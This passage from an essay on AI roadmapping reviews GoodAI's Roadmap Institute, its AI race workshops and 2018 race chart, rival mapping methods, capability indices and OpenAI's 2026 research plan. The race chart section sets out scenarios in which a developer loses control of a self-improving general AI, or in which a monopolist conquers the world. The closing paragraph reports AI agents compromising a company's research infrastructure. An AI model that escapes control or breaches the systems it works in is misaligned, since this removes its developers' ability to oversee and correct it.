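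Baroni and colleagues also make the two environments less distinct. They require instructions and feedback to come in language, but the tasks themselves could involve simple physics, with sensory data passing through the same stream of bits. A CommAI agent could then receive a visual environment too, though in an inconvenient format.

GoodAI soon adopted the system it had criticised. In February 2017 it opened a competition on gradual learning, and Rosa (2017) announced that the first round would use a version of CommAI-env. The training tasks would be based on CommAI-mini, and each would reuse skills from earlier ones. GoodAI may have had practical reasons for not using its own visual world, but it evidently thought it could put text-like tasks in a sensible order. The complexity analysis by Feyereisl and colleagues grew out of this round.

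### How the bet on language turned out

Rosa and Feyereisl called a language-centred approach more limited than their own and harder to assess, but they did not say it was too limited to make much progress. Systems trained largely on text have since become the main route to general abilities, which counts against that stronger claim.

Mikolov and colleagues were only partly right, because today's systems didn't follow their curriculum. They expected the machine to learn simple commands first and to read large amounts of text once it was able to. Developers of language models do roughly the reverse, training the model on an enormous quantity of text first and to follow instructions afterwards. School for AI and CommAI-env disagreed about relying on language, but both assumed that an agent should start with very simple tasks and work upwards. That assumption has held up less well than the reliance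 on language. Comparing the two approaches could hardly have revealed this weakness, since neither side questioned the assumption.

The evidence on sensory grounding is less clear. Researchers have used language models to plan what robots should do, which in 2016 might have seemed too difficult for a system trained mainly on text. But current models also learn from images, so this doesn't show how much grounding is necessary. To find out, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

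The measurement of difficulty has moved away from the kind of theory GoodAI hoped for. A common approach now is to ask how long a task would take a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which rates each model by the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time. Timing people works for both written and visual tasks and requires no account of how the machine represents the world, so it avoids GoodAI's worry without resolving it. However, it measures difficulty for people, and different things are hard for machines. A person who knows the notation can do most of the CommAI-mini tasks in seconds, so they would score near the bottom of such a scale, yet Baroni and colleagues thought the machine learning of 2017 would need an astronomical number of examples to learn them.

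## What did the Institute produce afterwards, and how was it judged?

GoodAI planned for the Institute to spend the first quarter of 2017 publishing a first comparison of roadmaps, getting others to help add more, and arguing for big-picture thinking in AI. Halfway through the quarter, Rosa (2017) wrote in *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge* that the next task was a workshop where AI researchers would propose, design and compare roadmaps, followed by a comparison report. He also wrote that GoodAI was already using the Institute's methods to check whether its own planned path was the most promising one.

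GoodAI's list of the Institute's events includes a likely candidate for that workshop. On 20 April, at the conference ML Prague, the Institute planned a 90-minute session to introduce its "first outcomes", though the entry has no details of them. The list also has a March workshop with Araya on theories of consciousness and a Berlin talk in May on how to get to general AI fast. It ends with a Prague workshop on the AI race on 28 May. (The participants' own report puts it on 29 May.)

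GoodAI's *Proposals* page, which collects the Institute's publications, links to three. Two are about the AI race and don't compare different groups' research plans. The third, *Back to the core of intelligence … to really move to the future* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017), is a guest essay by one of the Institute's outside advisers.

Both pages are incomplete. The events list omits a workshop that the Institute helped organise in Tokyo that October, and the *Proposals* page omits the report on the Prague workshop, so a comparison may have appeared elsewhere. The Institute's blog did carry a post on the subject. The pages do show a change of topic, since every event and publication that GoodAI records for the Institute from late May 2017 onward concerns the AI race.

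### Two workshops on the race

Six people attended the Prague workshop, four of them from GoodAI. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) warns that whoever builds general AI first might gain a lead that nobody else can close, so developers who think they are in a race have a reason to skimp on slow safety work.

They drew the race in two ways. One chart runs down the page as a single line of events, with the relevant actors, actions and risk factors grouped around each state of affairs. The other is a branching chart in which each node is a state of the world and each link is a decision by a company, a government or some rogue actor. GoodAI had made this second chart before the workshop, and a later version became the Institute's best-known roadmap.

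The participants soon found that a roadmap for the next few years looks quite different from one for the next century, and that developers disagree about which they need. Afanasjeva and colleagues ask what roadmap one should draw given a 25% chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it takes between 15 and 400 years. It's a good question, but one can't answer it with their two methods because neither can represent probabilities. Their most concrete proposal was an "AI safety helpline", which would let any developer use safety research anonymously, without disclosing what they were working on.

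Fourteen people attended the workshop in Tokyo on 13 October. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership report a view from the discussion that competition can be useful, and that managing a race might be better than avoiding one, which was the aim in the workshop's title. They also list pairs of opposing assumptions about general AI. For example, it might take a large, well-funded project, or depend on a few insights that a small group could have. It might be a single agent, or a set of narrow modules that are general only in combination.

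This list is arguably closer to the Institute's original purpose than either chart, because it identifies specific points where people disagree about the route to general AI. But it doesn't show who holds each assumption, so readers can't tell which research groups disagree.

### The 2018 chart

GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (28 September 2018) explains the finished chart. It follows an imaginary company, C1, through three scenarios. On the chart, green marks good outcomes, red marks bad ones and orange marks those in between.

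In one scenario, C1 builds general AI while its rivals are still racing to. C1 gets anxious, deploys the system before making sure it is safe, and loses control of it. If the system improves itself too fast for its developers to keep up, the result is either doomsday or a kind of coexistence in which some people merge with the AI and others don't. If it improves more slowly, there may be time to recover. The groups whose lives it disrupts push for action, C1 joins a safety consortium, and the consortium brings the system under control. Developers could then build a safe version openly.

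In another scenario, developers keep most of their research private but work hard on safety. They might start by cooperating on low-stakes safety issues and eventually form "United AI", a global body modelled on the United Nations whose members develop algorithms and safety measures together. They might also carry on in secret. Several general AIs could then appear at about the same time, because of a leak, because rivals were close behind, or because C1 gave its system away. This could lead to war between them or to a stable balance like the one after the Second World War. If C1 instead kept a monopoly, it could conquer the world, share the benefits or hoard them. It could also lose interest in the world and leave to explore the universe without anyone noticing.

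The remaining scenario is a gradual transition from narrow to general AI. Companies learn to trust each other in a consortium for the safety of narrow AI, and governments have time to arrange financial support for people who lose their jobs, perhaps through a universal basic income. But GoodAI points out that a company working only on general AI might never join such a consortium.

GoodAI concludes that collaboration between the main actors, through a safety consortium or something stronger like United AI, is one of the most important ways to avoid the worst outcomes. That may well be true, but the chart illustrates the claim more than it supports it, because GoodAI chose the branches, describes them as "a few vivid examples", and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. In the scenario where C1 loses control, the consortium succeeds only if the AI improves slowly. In the monopoly branch,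 the outcome depends on what C1 wants. It is also hard to say why a company in the lead would join a consortium, and GoodAI concedes that finding the right incentives remains one of the biggest challenges. It had put that question to the public in a round of its General AI Challenge, which produced six prize-winning entries.

The race chart has boxes and arrows like a research roadmap, but its arrows show alternative outcomes rather than required skills. Two arrows leaving a box in GoodAI's research roadmap mean that two later skills build on an earlier one and the machine needs both, while in the race chart they mean that one of two things will happen. Two arrows into a skill mean that a machine must have both earlier skills, whereas the race chart has arrows from two scenarios leading to "powerful and safe AGI", and either scenario is enough. A partial order of skills therefore can't represent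 the race chart without changing its meaning.

The race chart also differs from a comparison of research plans because it gives one organisation's view of what an invented company might do. A comparison reports what several real groups intend to do, and those groups can object if it misdescribes them. The chart can still be useful for thinking about policy, but it can't show where the field agrees.

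### An outside assessment and a rival method

Gruetzemacher and Paradice assessed the Institute's work fairly favorably in 2019. They credited the Institute with having "thoroughly identified the benefits and uses for roadmaps to AGI". They called its chart less technical than the other roadmaps they discussed and "simply a flow chart of possible future scenarios", but added that it may be the closest existing example of what they wanted to produce.

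This makes sense if we separate form from content. The plan by Mikolov and colleagues and the ingredients listed by Lake and colleagues had technical content, but Gruetzemacher and Paradice complain in their companion paper that neither included a graph of how the parts fit together. The Institute had drawn a graph but left out the technology, and the 2009 workshop had produced milestones without routes. Gruetzemacher and Paradice judged that none of these efforts had produced a map of the paths to general AI.

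They use "map" to mean a lattice of many connected paths, which is their own standard and a demanding one. But the Institute had promised a summary of where roadmaps branch and converge, which would have needed something similar.

Their alternative adapts scenario network mapping, a planning technique from 2005. It produces a directed graph (points joined by arrows) with one layer for technologies and another for milestones. Participants build the graph from event trees. To make an event tree, they write a technology or milestone on a large sticky note in the middle of a sheet of paper, put whatever has to come before it on the left, and put what it could lead to on the right. If a note is too vague, they can break it into smaller parts and map those too.

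The work takes four half-day workshops, about 16 hours in all, ideally with 15 to 20 experts:

1. The participants identify the technologies behind current AI, vote on the most important recent milestones, and make event trees for them.
2. They list different visions of general AI. One group then works forward from the present while another works backward from those visions.
3. They join the two sets of trees with coloured ribbon, look for gaps, and send small groups off to fill them.
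4. They vote on which links to keep, then add a layer of future milestones.

The graph can hold several routes, so the experts don't have to agree on one. This deals well with the problem in 2009, when experts argued for the roadmaps that suited their own research. The voting is more worrying. Gruetzemacher and Paradice want to uncover hidden problems and opportunities, but the group discards unpopular ideas at several points. An idea that only one of the 20 experts believes in could be dropped by the final afternoon, even if it is right. The Institute's plan to work from published roadmaps had an advantage here, because nobody votes on what another group has written.

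The method was also largely untested. Gruetzemacher and Paradice had tried it in one development workshop with early-career researchers, which they used to design the process. A large majority of the participants found the exercise illuminating and very valuable. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the resulting map was any good.

### Mapping minds, and GoodAI's next roadmap

The Institute is also listed as an affiliation on *Mapping Intelligence*, in which Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues propose an "atlas of intelligence" covering humans, other animals, AI systems, and combinations of them. Feyereisl, one of the 16 authors, lists both the Institute and GoodAI, and Hernández-Orallo is the corresponding author. The Leverhulme Trust supported the project through a research centre, so it wasn't really a product of the Institute.

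The atlas would combine an inventory of minds, a catalogue of behavioural tests, and a store of results. Bhatnagar and colleagues observe that existing maps of minds tend to be either broad or well grounded in data. One chart they reproduce places a wide range of beings by how human-like and how conscious they are, but its positions are guesses. Another uses test scores for physical and social skills, but covers only children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The researchers wanted to include measurements across the whole range of minds and let users choose the dimensions.

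That freedom avoids a difficulty the Institute faced, because nobody has to agree on a single vocabulary beforehand. But the atlas maps minds that exist or have existed, along with a few imaginary ones, and has no place for a research group's plan to build a new one.

GoodAI itself continued making roadmaps. GoodAI (2021) published its research plan for 2021/22 on 4 June, covering four areas: learning to learn, lifelong learning, open-endedness, and generalisation to new kinds of problem. All four supported work on Badger, an architecture in which many modules follow the same learned rules but each has its own internal state. An outer training loop finds a way of learning, which an inner loop then uses throughout the agent's life. On its website, GoodAI now calls the older, ordered list of skills its "previous research roadmap".

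The new plan sorts GoodAI's own projects and those of outside researchers with GoodAI grants under the same four headings, so a reader can see who is working on what. The Institute had hoped to do something similar on a larger scale, for everyone. But a common vocabulary is much easier to find among these researchers, because GoodAI funded them for work that fitted Badger. One grant went to Tomas Mikolov, lead author of the 2015 plan for teaching a machine through language.

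The plan also distinguishes *compositional* skills from *transformational* ones. A compositional skill is part of another skill, which stops working if the part is removed. A transformational skill, such as reading, is used to learn other things, and the agent keeps what it learned even if it loses the skill. This distinction would have been useful in the 2016 roadmap, because GoodAI had previously said only that skills build on one another, which could mean either.

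### Comparing progress now

In early 2017, GoodAI's office had a clock counting down to general AI. Rosa said it read 3,482 days and 11 hours, so it would reach zero around 1 September 2026. He also said he didn't know when general AI would arrive, and that it could take 3 years or 30. By the time the clock was due to run out, people were mostly comparing AI by what existing models could do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a good example. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score. In its simplest form, such a curve is

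$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI works out the relative difficulty of two benchmarks from models that have taken both.

Those overlaps do much of what the Institute wanted a common terminology to do. The scores put benchmarks on one scale, so nobody has to decide whether two of them test the same skill, but most of the detail is lost. As Epoch AI acknowledges, a value on the index is an abstract number by itself. It can't show which skills a model lacks or which should come next, and a plan has no score until somebody carries it out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has developed a framework for policymakers, but it too evaluates what AI can do rather than plans for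 building it.

Companies still announce plans. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI says it aims to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reports that it has reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

The Institute's format could represent part of this. OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. All six would count as skills under GoodAI's broad definition. The dependencies between them would be harder to represent, because the six phases describe how a project proceeds, and OpenAI doesn't claim that a machine must master one before learning the next. OpenAI's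 agents do very little high-level planning so far, but people still set its research priorities. The agents' small role may therefore partly reflect what researchers choose to delegate, and it doesn't necessarily mean that planning comes last.

Even the obvious arrow, from intern to researcher, doesn't quite fit. In GoodAI's roadmap, a single agent acquires skills and reuses them. OpenAI's agents write code and monitor experiments for the people building their successors, so the earlier system helps produce the later one but doesn't necessarily become part of it. The format also has no place for the date or for how much human help the system needs. The second omission would matter because over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention.

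OpenAI's goal is also conditional, because the company says it will slow or stop development if it can't sufficiently safeguard its systems. Unlike a list of skills, the 2018 race chart could show this condition, because its links are decisions. It would need an extra branch for problems found before deployment, since C1 loses control only after it deploys its AI. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.
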